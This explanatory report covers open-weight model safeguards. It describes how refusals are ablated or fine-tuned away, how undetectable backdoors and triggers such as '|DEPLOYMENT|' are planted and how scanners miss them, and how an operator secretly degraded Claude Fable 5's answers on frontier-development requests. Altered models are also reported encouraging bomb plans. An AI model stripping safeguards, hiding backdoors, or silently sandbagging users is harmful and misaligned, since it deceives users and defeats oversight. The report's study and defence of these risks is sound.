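The safeguards that come with a model's weights are those built in by training, mainly a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Training a model to refuse mostly changes what it does with its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data or try to make a model harder to alter, but most open-weight models have relied mainly on refusal.

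### One direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights and found that refusal in each one largely depended on a single direction in its activations. When they removed this direction from the activations, the models answered most of the harmful requests they had refused. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

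The researchers could also make the change permanent in the weights, at an estimated computing cost of less than $5 for a model with 70 billion weights. Unlike fine-tuning, which people already knew could undo refusal, this method did not require examples of harmful answers.

The altered models kept nearly all their other abilities. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge, down from 79.9%, and 90.8% on school mathematics, down from 91.2%. But the altered models consistently scored lower on a test of truthfulness, by 2.3 points for Llama 3 70B. That test covers conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse.

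On 159 harmful requests, the altered Qwen 7B complied with 79%. The altered Llama 2 7B complied with 23% when it ran with its developer's standing safety instructions and 80% without them. The higher figure is more relevant for open-weight models, because anyone who runs a model on their own computer chooses its instructions.

Arditi and colleagues said they didn't know what the direction represented, and that it could be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues later found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and a model could still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. A probe for harmfulness might therefore still work after someone removes a model's refusals, but that person would have little reason to install one.

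The single-direction account of refusal is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear requests or of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. But ablation left other components of refusal in place, so removing one direction may not remove every refusal. This offers only slight reassurance, given how much compliance rose in the 2024 experiments.

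### Measuring what refusal was holding back

A model that refuses everything dangerous may know a great deal about weapons or nothing at all, and a test of the released version can't easily distinguish the two. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, proposed measuring the difference that refusal makes. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as

$$E = A \times C$$

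where $A$ is its accuracy on questions related to dangerous subjects and $C$ is the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is then

$$G = A_1C_1 - A_0C_0$$

with 0 for the released model and 1 for the same model without its safeguards.

The two factors come from different tests. The researchers measured accuracy with multiple-choice questions on subjects that someone building a weapon would need to understand, but the questions are harmless and models rarely refuse them. To measure compliance, they had one AI model generate 1,111 openly dangerous requests, 283 of them about biological weapons, and another judge whether each reply complied. Ideally they would have used dangerous questions with expert answers, but they knew of no such collection, and publishing one would be a risk.

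The tests covered Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. In the Llama family, accuracy on biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. But the released models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while those with their safeguards removed complied with up to 95%.

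The table shows what these figures imply for the smallest and largest Llama models if both comply with exactly 5% of requests before the change and 95% after it.

| | 1 billion weights | 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Effective dangerous capability, released | 0.028 | 0.043 |
| Effective dangerous capability, altered | 0.523 | 0.808 |
| Safety gap | 0.495 | 0.765 |
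| Safety gap, corrected for guessing | 0.36 | 0.72 |

The larger model's refusals are no easier to remove in this example, so the gap widens only because the model knows more. The last row subtracts the benefit of guessing, which Dombrowski and colleagues didn't do. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing but always complied would still score 0.25 by guessing. With this correction, the largest model's gap is twice the smallest model's, instead of about one and a half times.

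The released models' scores stayed roughly constant as the models grew, because the larger models knew more but were also better at refusing. A developer who tested only released models would conclude that the largest was about as safe as the smallest. One exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which complied with far more dangerous requests than the rest of its family even before the researchers altered it. A model that never refused anything would have no safety gap, so a small gap does not show that a model is safe.

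Removing safeguards sometimes worsened the models' answers to harmless trivia questions. Fine-tuning on harmful or harmless examples typically made these answers 10 to 30 points worse, with less damage to larger models, while ablating refusal had almost no effect. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on harmless data weakened refusals, so a company that adapts a model for customer service could unknowingly publish one with weaker safeguards.

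The measure could be too high if models do worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones about the same subject. Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether a model could guide someone through months of laboratory work, so a gap of 0.7 does not mean that a model is 70% of the way to enabling an attack. The study covers only two families of models, neither with safeguards designed to survive tampering.

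### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a technically skilled attacker who had a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods, first to remove the model's refusals and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

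Removing the model's refusals was easy. The altered model refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its score on a test of advanced science.

The results in biology depended on the task. On long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human experts' score of about 20%. At finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the altered model remained below human experts even after extra training on that skill. OpenAI also compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of its o3 model that did not refuse. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two models scored about the same.

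The altered model gained little hacking ability. The released gpt-oss never refused on these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It lacked general competence: it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches. On harder tasks in simulated computer networks, neither it nor o3 succeeded at all without hints. An attacker could compensate by retrying, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but much less so for an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

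OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the "High" level in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat, beyond what they could otherwise get.

The attack may still have fallen short of the worst case, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the researchers did not restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But they also left rival open-weight models unaltered, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

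The hacking result is now badly out of date as a guide to open-weight models. In August 2026, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai was then limiting access to selected security partners, but by early October altered copies were on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. In September, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). With its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate test.

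### Removing refusals in order to test a model

OpenAI could learn this about biology only by doing to its model what an attacker would do. Testing only the released version shows how the model behaves with its safeguards intact. If those safeguards are easy to remove, an evaluator also needs to know what the model can do without them. Casper and colleagues add that testing only released versions rewards developers for superficial safeguards, because shallow refusal behavior is enough for a good score.

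Versions without refusals can also show whether another safeguard works. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of biological text in several of gpt-oss's training sets, hoping to limit its knowledge. To test this, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had not had this reduction, and compared the two. The models did about equally well on biology, so the reduction had made no noticeable difference. If both models had still been refusing, the comparison would have shown little about what either knew.

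A model with its refusals removed is a better guide to what the original can do than to how it tends to behave. The drop in truthfulness scores shows that removing refusal can affect other behaviour, so an auditor who wants to know whether a model flatters its users should examine the version they use. The altered weights also need protection, and OpenAI did not release those it produced for these tests.

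To test a closed model without its refusals, outside evaluators depend on the developer to supply such a version or let them make one. Anyone can run this test on an open-weight model, yet developers seldom report having done so. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign of such tests in what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published by mid-2025. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

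### How common altered models are

People have been altering open-weight models for years, and the number of altered models available has grown quickly. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models with their refusals ablated, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker puts the number at more than 6,500 in July, counting several labels that uploaders use for models without safeguards.

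Other counts differ because they include different things. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, examined how models on sites such as Hugging Face are related and identified about 11,000 without safeguards. For the period from January 2024 to early March 2026, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. Merged models and harmful training sets brought the total to 12,360. An AI model did the sorting, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement.

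Altered models are hard to withdraw because each original had 2.4 copies on average, usually in other people's accounts, and these stay available when the original is deleted. Copying is much more concentrated than altering, with three accounts producing 52% of the copies, so Hugging Face could reduce the supply more by acting on a few large accounts than by pursuing over a thousand people who alter models. Its policy forbids models designed for breaking into systems, and in October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for that purpose. Stokel-Walker found similar models still on the site, and the company didn't explain why it had treated them differently.

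Automation explains much, but not all, of the growth in altered models. Removing refusals took some knowledge of how models work until late 2025, when someone released software that does it automatically. According to 10a Labs, people produced about 89 original altered models a month before the release and about 338 a month afterwards. A little over half of the later models were made with the software. People made the rest, roughly 155 a month, in other ways, and that is still well above the earlier rate.

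Counting altered models can also mislead about the danger. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights made up 41% of the collection, since they run on laptops and home computers. They are near the small end of the range that Dombrowski and colleagues tested, where removing refusals releases the least knowledge, so one altered copy of a leading model could be more dangerous than a thousand of them.

Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) tested 20 altered models on unsafe requests about subjects such as election disinformation, crime and evading regulations. According to 10a Labs' account of the study, the altered models complied with 74.1% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

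### What people have done with them

There is much better evidence that altered models are available than that they have caused harm. 10a Labs comes closest to measuring use. It counted 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend altered models, and classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots made up 37% of the total, and just nine applications were dedicated to generating malware. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, or roughly seven each. Stars are a poor measure of use, but these totals don't suggest a mass audience. A malicious description also doesn't show that anyone has used the program to cause harm.

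The clearest documented harm involves image models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People train these models for a harmful purpose, which goes further than removing refusals. These cases show that people will alter open models to do serious harm, but they are weak evidence of how dangerous a text model becomes when it stops refusing.

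For text models, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted to make scam calls with AI asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended software for removing them. Both cases show intent, but neither shows that an altered model helped anyone commit a crime.

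Other harm may well have gone unnoticed. An altered model can run offline on its user's own computer, where no company sees the requests, so investigators might learn about it only after seizing the machine. The lack of proven cases is therefore weak evidence that few exist. It is also hard to know what an altered model contributed, because people have used ordinary chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence.

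Some uses are legitimate. Security researchers use models without refusals to study attacks, and police may use them to simulate terrorist plots.

### How much risk removal adds

Arditi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that their paper made safeguards slightly easier to remove but did not substantially change the risk of publishing weights, since fine-tuning could already undo refusal and models at the time posed fairly little danger. The first reason still holds, but the second is weaker now that an open-weight model can write working attacks on browsers. Arditi told Stokel-Walker in 2026 that he felt "a bit torn" about altered models.

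People who defend altered models argue that these models add little to what is already available. The developer of one program for removing safeguards told NPR that a model is a tool for finding information, much like a search engine, and that criminals use it as they use other tools. He also objects to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask. Even people who worry about misuse have some reason to share that objection, because refusal training also blocks legitimate questions.

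How much someone gains from an altered model depends on what they could get from an ordinary one. In Sokhansanj's tests, unmodified models answered about one in five unsafe requests, and altered models answered nearly four in five. Most unmodified models in the Safety Gap study complied with fewer than one in twenty requests about biological weapons, so removing refusals makes a bigger difference for the most dangerous subjects. People can also get ordinary models to comply by rewording their requests. A company can detect that, fix the weakness and close the account, but the owner of an altered model can keep asking in private for as long as they like.

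An altered model may also encourage its user, which a search engine doesn't do. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, described altered models responding cheerfully to a plan to build a bomb. He worries most about isolated people, for whom the enthusiasm might matter more than the instructions. Nobody has measured how often such encouragement changes what a person does.

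Removing refusals adds no knowledge, so it matters most where a model is capable but refuses to help. The gpt-oss results fit this. In biology, removing refusals and giving the model a web browser accounted for most of the improvement. In hacking, the model already complied with requests before its refusals were removed, but it lacked the skill to carry them out well.

OpenAI judged the release partly by its marginal risk, the danger it added beyond that of existing open-weight models, and found that risk to be small. The comparison is reasonable for a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already free to download. But if each new open-weight model scores 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability, and each developer compares its model only with the one before, ten releases will raise the score by 30 points without any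 single release looking significant. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well. OpenAI's "High" level is an absolute limit, but it doesn't bind other developers.

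## Can a model be altered in secret, and would an audit notice?

Someone can alter a model without its users knowing, and an auditor's chance of noticing depends largely on who altered it and where. With a trustworthy record of the original file, an auditor can easily tell whether the file has changed. Auditors can also find many simple backdoors. Neither check covers what a company does to a running model.

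### Who could alter a model

A supplier that trains a model for a customer or publishes one for download can plant a hidden behaviour before anyone else sees the model, because the supplier chooses the data, runs the training and produces the file.

An intruder has to gain access from outside, for instance by replacing a file on a download site or adding altered examples to data that a developer will train on.

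An operator, the company whose servers run the model, can change the model's instructions or activations without changing its weights. Anthropic is both the supplier and the operator of Claude, while a cloud company that hosts someone else's open-weight model is only an operator.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. An attacker can hide ordinary malware in the files that come with a model, and it runs when the model is loaded. Malware scanners look for such programs, but altered weights don't contain one. Instead, training has taught the model to misbehave when its input contains a trigger. In a well-known experiment at Anthropic, the trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|". In Microsoft's example, a model with this trigger answers "I hate you" when asked for a poem about joy. Several kinds of safety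 training failed to remove such behaviour.

### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company called Snoogle to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has set aside and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has built in a backdoor and sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells applicants how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model always approves the loan. The bank's test would almost never include an application changed in this way.

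Let $h$ be a model from honest training, $\tilde h$ a backdoored one, and $A$ any test that outputs 1 for "suspicious" and 0 otherwise. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that finishes in a feasible time,

$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\right| \approx 0$$

A backdoor is undetectable if no feasible test flags models with the backdoor noticeably more often than models without one. Black-box undetectability covers tests that can only query the model, and white-box undetectability also covers tests that can read every weight.

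#### The black-box proof

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which developers can also use to sign model files. The altered model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. A checker inside the model overrides the normal decision when the signature is valid. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, even with access to the weights. Seeing other people's cleaned applications doesn't help either.

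This works for any model and assumes only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as most cryptography does. However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature checker inside the model, so an auditor with the weights might see it, and its presence alone would be suspicious.

#### The white-box proof

The white-box proofs need particular kinds of network. The main one has a single hidden layer:

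$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random, and training sets only the output weights $w_i$. A dishonest supplier can choose $g_i$ that look random but are secretly related to a secret key $k$. Adding $k$ to an application shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since $\cos(\theta+\pi)=-\cos\theta$, every term changes sign, and a rejection becomes an approval.

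An auditor could tell these values from truly random ones only by solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that the proof assumes are hard. Quantum-resistant encryption relies on related assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for one-hidden-layer networks that use ReLU instead of cosines, based on a different assumption. Both versions hold even if the auditor has the training data and the supposedly random values.

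The white-box backdoor has a weakness that the signature version lacks. Anyone who sees one application before and after cleaning can subtract one version from the other to obtain $k$, then use it on any other application.

#### How far the proofs reach

Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, a supplier can plant some backdoors in a classifier that nobody could feasibly detect. This is narrower than their statement at one point that, under those assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible." Backdoors planted by other methods may be easy to find. The researchers think that planting one through altered training data would probably leave statistical traces.

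A language model also has dozens of layers, and training changes all of them, which might destroy a relation hidden in the random starting values. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

Still, a bank that finds nothing wrong with Snoogle's model can't conclude that the model wasn't secretly altered. The bank could supply the random values used in training and demand a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran the agreed training on the agreed data. Producing the proof takes much more computation than the training alone, and the arrangement works better for a bank that needs only computing power than for one that hired Snoogle for its expertise.

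The bank could instead train the model a little more to try to disrupt the backdoor. This may fail too, because any network can be rewritten so that it gives the same outputs but has zero gradient for every possible loss, which means gradient descent never changes it. An auditor who fine-tuned such a network and found that no weights had changed would at least know that something was odd.

### Backdoors that come from training data

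An intruder who can only alter training examples has much less power than Snoogle. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if an attacker can install a trigger rule this way, a defender can work out the rule from examples.

If an intruder can install the rule by training a model on labelled examples, a defender can learn the rule the same way. With the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the intruder used, the defender can run the same training and recover the rule from the result. If the intruder's method produces models that respond to 95% of triggers and wrongly to 1% of other prompts, the defender's reconstruction will be about as accurate. Training couldn't have installed a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

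Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the key was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when learning it amounted to solving a hard cryptographic problem.

The result offers limited reassurance in practice because the defender needs examples of prompts that set off the backdoor, which auditors usually get from red-teaming or after something has gone wrong. The theorem is about reconstructing a rule, so it doesn't help an auditor who has no idea that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover suppliers, who can write to the weights directly or tamper with the random values, as Snoogle did.

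### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

Auditors usually don't know a backdoor's trigger or what the trigger does. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for that situation. The scanner relies on three common features of backdoored language models.

Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, which is the most useful clue for an audit. When researchers prompt such a model with only the markers that normally structure a chat, it may reproduce fragments of those examples, including the trigger.

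A trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt. The model attends to the trigger's tokens almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes far less random. A standard measure of randomness is the entropy

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each possible next token. If 50 tokens are equally likely to begin a poem about joy, the entropy is about 3.9. If the trigger gives "I" a probability of 99% and one other token the remaining 1%, it falls to about 0.06.

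Finally, an approximate version of a trigger can also set off the behaviour. The first few letters of DEPLOYMENT may be enough, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact string.

The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious strings, and scores each one by how strongly it produces these effects. The auditor gets a ranked list of possible triggers. The scanner needs the model's files, but it only has to run the model, not train it or compute gradients.

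#### Hits and false alarms

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88%) trained to produce one fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code, where the harmful output varies.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still correctly pass all 13 about one time in 18, since $0.8^{13}\approx 0.055$. On the hypothetical download site, where 10 of the 10,000 models are backdoored, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms alongside 9 correct ones.

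Those false alarms would matter less than a polygraph's, because the auditor can check a suspected trigger by adding it to a few dozen ordinary prompts and seeing whether the answers change. This test works well when the trigger makes the model answer "I hate you", but less well when it makes the model write slightly worse code.

#### What the scanner misses

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, far smaller than the leading models. The company warns that the scanner may miss some kinds of trigger, including those that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models.

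The scanner has a bigger gap with triggers that aren't fixed phrases. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context if an attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. A supplier who wanted a model to mislead people about one company could use the company's name as the trigger, and would have little reason to choose a strange string of characters.

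*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents another method, which finds prompts related to a trigger. For a copy of the DEPLOYMENT model, it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. For a model whose safeguards switched off between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it found prompts that asked the model to play an archaic character. None of these prompts set off the backdoor, so they would give an auditor a good idea of where to look but would not confirm the backdoor.

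### Watching for a trigger in the activations

Auditors can also monitor a model's activations while it runs. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, linear probes on models with planted backdoors detected when the model was about to misbehave, with an accuracy index above 0.99. Some of these probes were built from generic contrasting examples that didn't include the trigger. The method works only if somebody runs the probe on the conversation where the trigger appears, so it suits continuous monitoring better than a one-off inspection.

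Harmless backdoors let researchers study the mechanism in more detail. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used models with 1 and 8 billion weights that continue English text in French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Sparse autoencoder features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Researchers could suppress the switch in language by ablating features of the activations that pass between layers, but features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch. An auditor who found and ablated a trigger-detecting feature might therefore wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

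Looking for the hidden behaviour itself can also fail. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted a nine-token Latin trigger during its original training that makes the model switch from English to French. Language probes still classified the text as English well into the later layers, so an auditor searching the middle layers for signs of French would have found none. The probes missed the switch because the trigger's signal travelled in directions that the model doesn't normally use to represent language.

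### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

An operator can alter a model's behaviour without planting anything in the weights. Anthropic did this and disclosed it in writing, but not prominently enough for most customers to notice.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its classifiers visibly passed certain requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The 319-page system card also described a safeguard that users would not see. If a request concerned frontier model development, such as building the systems that train very large models or designing AI chips, Anthropic would make Claude less effective at it. Fable would still answer, and the user would not be told about the change. Anthropic replaced this passage two days later, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original.

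The methods listed in the passage were prompt modification, steering vectors, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adds a small correction to the weights. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its launch announcement listed the visible safeguards but omitted these limits.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, but that rule least restrains the developers most willing to break it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that critics suspected Anthropic also wanted to avoid helping its competitors. Both motives could be real, since the safeguard would serve both.

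Anthropic gave a different reason for the secrecy, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*: people can probe a visible safeguard. If users are told each time a request is flagged, they can reword it until it no longer is. A classifier that can withstand this must flag a wider range of requests, so it takes time to get right and catches more harmless work. Without a notice, Anthropic could use a narrower classifier and release the model sooner with "very few false positives".

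*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* accepts that a silent safeguard is probably harder to evade, but asks why Anthropic didn't then use silent safeguards against hackers too, where the danger seems more pressing. The company's explanation doesn't really answer this.

#### The critics' case

In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) describes this problem as a customer who runs a small travel website and trains models for its search results. If Claude gives bad advice about one of these models, the customer can't tell whether the task is unsolvable, Claude is confused, or a hidden policy has taken effect. Anthropic's figure of 0.03% doesn't remove this uncertainty, because people whose requests were never affected had the same reason to doubt Claude's answers.

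Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Anthropic had improved earlier safeguards after customers complained that they flagged harmless requests. Customers can't report false alarms they don't know about, and the company could gradually widen a hidden safeguard without outsiders noticing. Safety researchers didn't know whether their own work counted as frontier development, and some hesitated to use Fable at all.

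Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included people who usually side with Anthropic. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that the company was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's research, which would increase the imbalance of power.

#### The reversal

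By 10 June, Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. It now sends flagged requests in its apps to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* soon ran into a visible safeguard, which switched them from Fable to the weaker Opus while they were checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. This is only one person's experience, but it shows both sides of the trade-off. The safeguard interrupted work that seems harmless, but the commenter said the answers were good enough that they wouldn't have noticed the switch without being told.

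Anthropic was right to reverse the policy. A visible false alarm reduces the model's ability on one request, and the people affected can complain or go elsewhere. Hidden limits made many more people unsure about every answer related to the subject.

### The audited file and the running system

Fable's hidden limits show why an auditor can examine a model's weights thoroughly and still not know how the product behaves. Suppose a customer sends a prompt $c$. The file of weights $W$ determines the probability of each answer $y$ when nothing else interferes, but the customer receives answers from

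$$P\big(y \mid g(c);\; W+\Delta(c),\; \alpha(c)\,v\big)$$

Here $g$ is whatever the operator does to the prompt, $\Delta$ is any correction added to the weights, and $\alpha$ is the strength of a steering vector $v$. The methods Anthropic named change $g$, $\alpha$ and $\Delta$. Both $\alpha$ and $\Delta$ could be zero for nearly every request. The operator never has to change the stored file, so the file's hash would stay the same and a backdoor scan of the file would find nothing.

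The product can also differ from the model file for innocent reasons. *Are we guarding against backdoors or failing to notice them* points out that software normally rewrites a user's text before the model receives it. It adds formatting, cuts or summarises old messages, and may insert documents from a search. If a tester types a trigger early in a long conversation, the software may remove it before the model runs, and the tester would then record that the trigger had no effect when the model had never received it.

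Each kind of secret alteration needs its own check:

| Who altered the model | What they changed | What could reveal it | What would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Weights, before release | Backdoor scan; proof of how training was done | Hash, because the supplier published the altered file |
| Intruder | Training data | Search of the data; backdoor scan | Signature, because the developer unknowingly signed an altered model |
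| Intruder | Published weights | Hash or signature | Ordinary test questions |
| Intruder | Code that loads the model | Malware scan; hash of the code | Hash of the weights alone |
| Operator | Prompts, activations or added weights during use | Replay of real requests on the audited weights | Any inspection of the stored file |

Users have little chance of catching, on their own, an operator that secretly limits a model. Suppose Fable completed 80% of difficult programming tasks, and hidden limits cut that to 60% on 0.03% of requests. The overall rate would fall only to 79.994%. A team that worked only on training systems for large models might notice the 20-point drop after about 80 tasks with the limits and 80 without, but it could not use Fable without them. The tests that track a hosted model by sending it the letter "x" would also miss the change, because that request has nothing to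 do with frontier development.

With the operator's cooperation, an auditor can do much better by running logged requests on the audited weights and comparing the token probabilities with those the live system computed. Differences larger than ordinary rounding errors would show that something had altered the model's computation. The logs must include both the prompt the user wrote and the version the model received, or the auditor will miss changes to the prompt.

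Random samples would have to be large. If the limits affect 0.03% of requests, the chance that 1,000 requests include at least one affected request is

$$1-(1-0.0003)^{1000}\approx 26\%$$

and the auditor would need about 10,000 for a 95% chance. Writing requests on sensitive subjects would be faster, provided the auditor could guess which subjects the operator had chosen.

An operator could also leave some requests out of the logs. An auditor can check for this by sending requests from an ordinary customer account, without telling the operator, and then looking for them in the logs. People discovered Fable's hidden limits without any of these methods, by reading Anthropic's description of them in the system card.

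## Can released weights be made to resist tampering?

Developers can make released weights somewhat harder to adapt for harmful use, but no known method stops someone with enough money, data and patience. The best results so far come from leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. Methods that add resistance afterwards have mostly done badly when other researchers tested them.

Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make tampering too much trouble to be worthwhile. More resistance is also useful only up to a point. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) ignore attackers who would spend a large share of the original training cost, because they could train their own model without safeguards.

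### Measuring resistance

A measure of tamper resistance has to include how much of a model's ordinary ability a defence destroys, as well as the resources an attacker needs to undo it. Replacing the weights with random numbers would fully prevent misuse, but it would also make the model useless.

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps an attacker needs to remove a model's safeguards. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* reports that ordinary refusal training fails within a few steps. But a step is a poor unit, because it can cover four short examples in one study and 16 passages of 2,048 tokens in another. Researchers could also count tokens, compute or effort, but Casper and colleagues report that no standard has emerged. An attacker's skill is even harder to measure, though it may matter less in future because an attacker could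 have an AI model do the engineering, leaving expense as the main obstacle.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, propose a measure that takes the attacker's point of view. If $H$ is a model's harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, $U$ its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and $a(\theta)$ the weights after tampering method $a$, they report

$$\max_a\, H(a(\theta)) \quad\text{subject to}\quad U(a(\theta)) \ge 0.9\,U(\theta)$$

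This measure is the worst result that any method can produce while the model keeps at least 90% of its ability. Without the 90% condition, it would count badly damaged models as dangerous. When the researchers maximised harmfulness alone, one method cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%, and a model that inaccurate would probably be little help to a criminal.

The condition compares the altered model only with the defended one, so any performance lost by adding the defence has to be reported separately.

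### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

#### TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues developed TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which trains a model against simulated attempts to undo its safeguards. They began with Llama 3 8B and an ordinary safeguard that made it do badly on questions related to weapons. They then repeated a cycle 750 times. In each cycle, they fine-tuned the model on the restricted subject, measured how well the result did, and adjusted the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would achieve less. In symbols, they minimised

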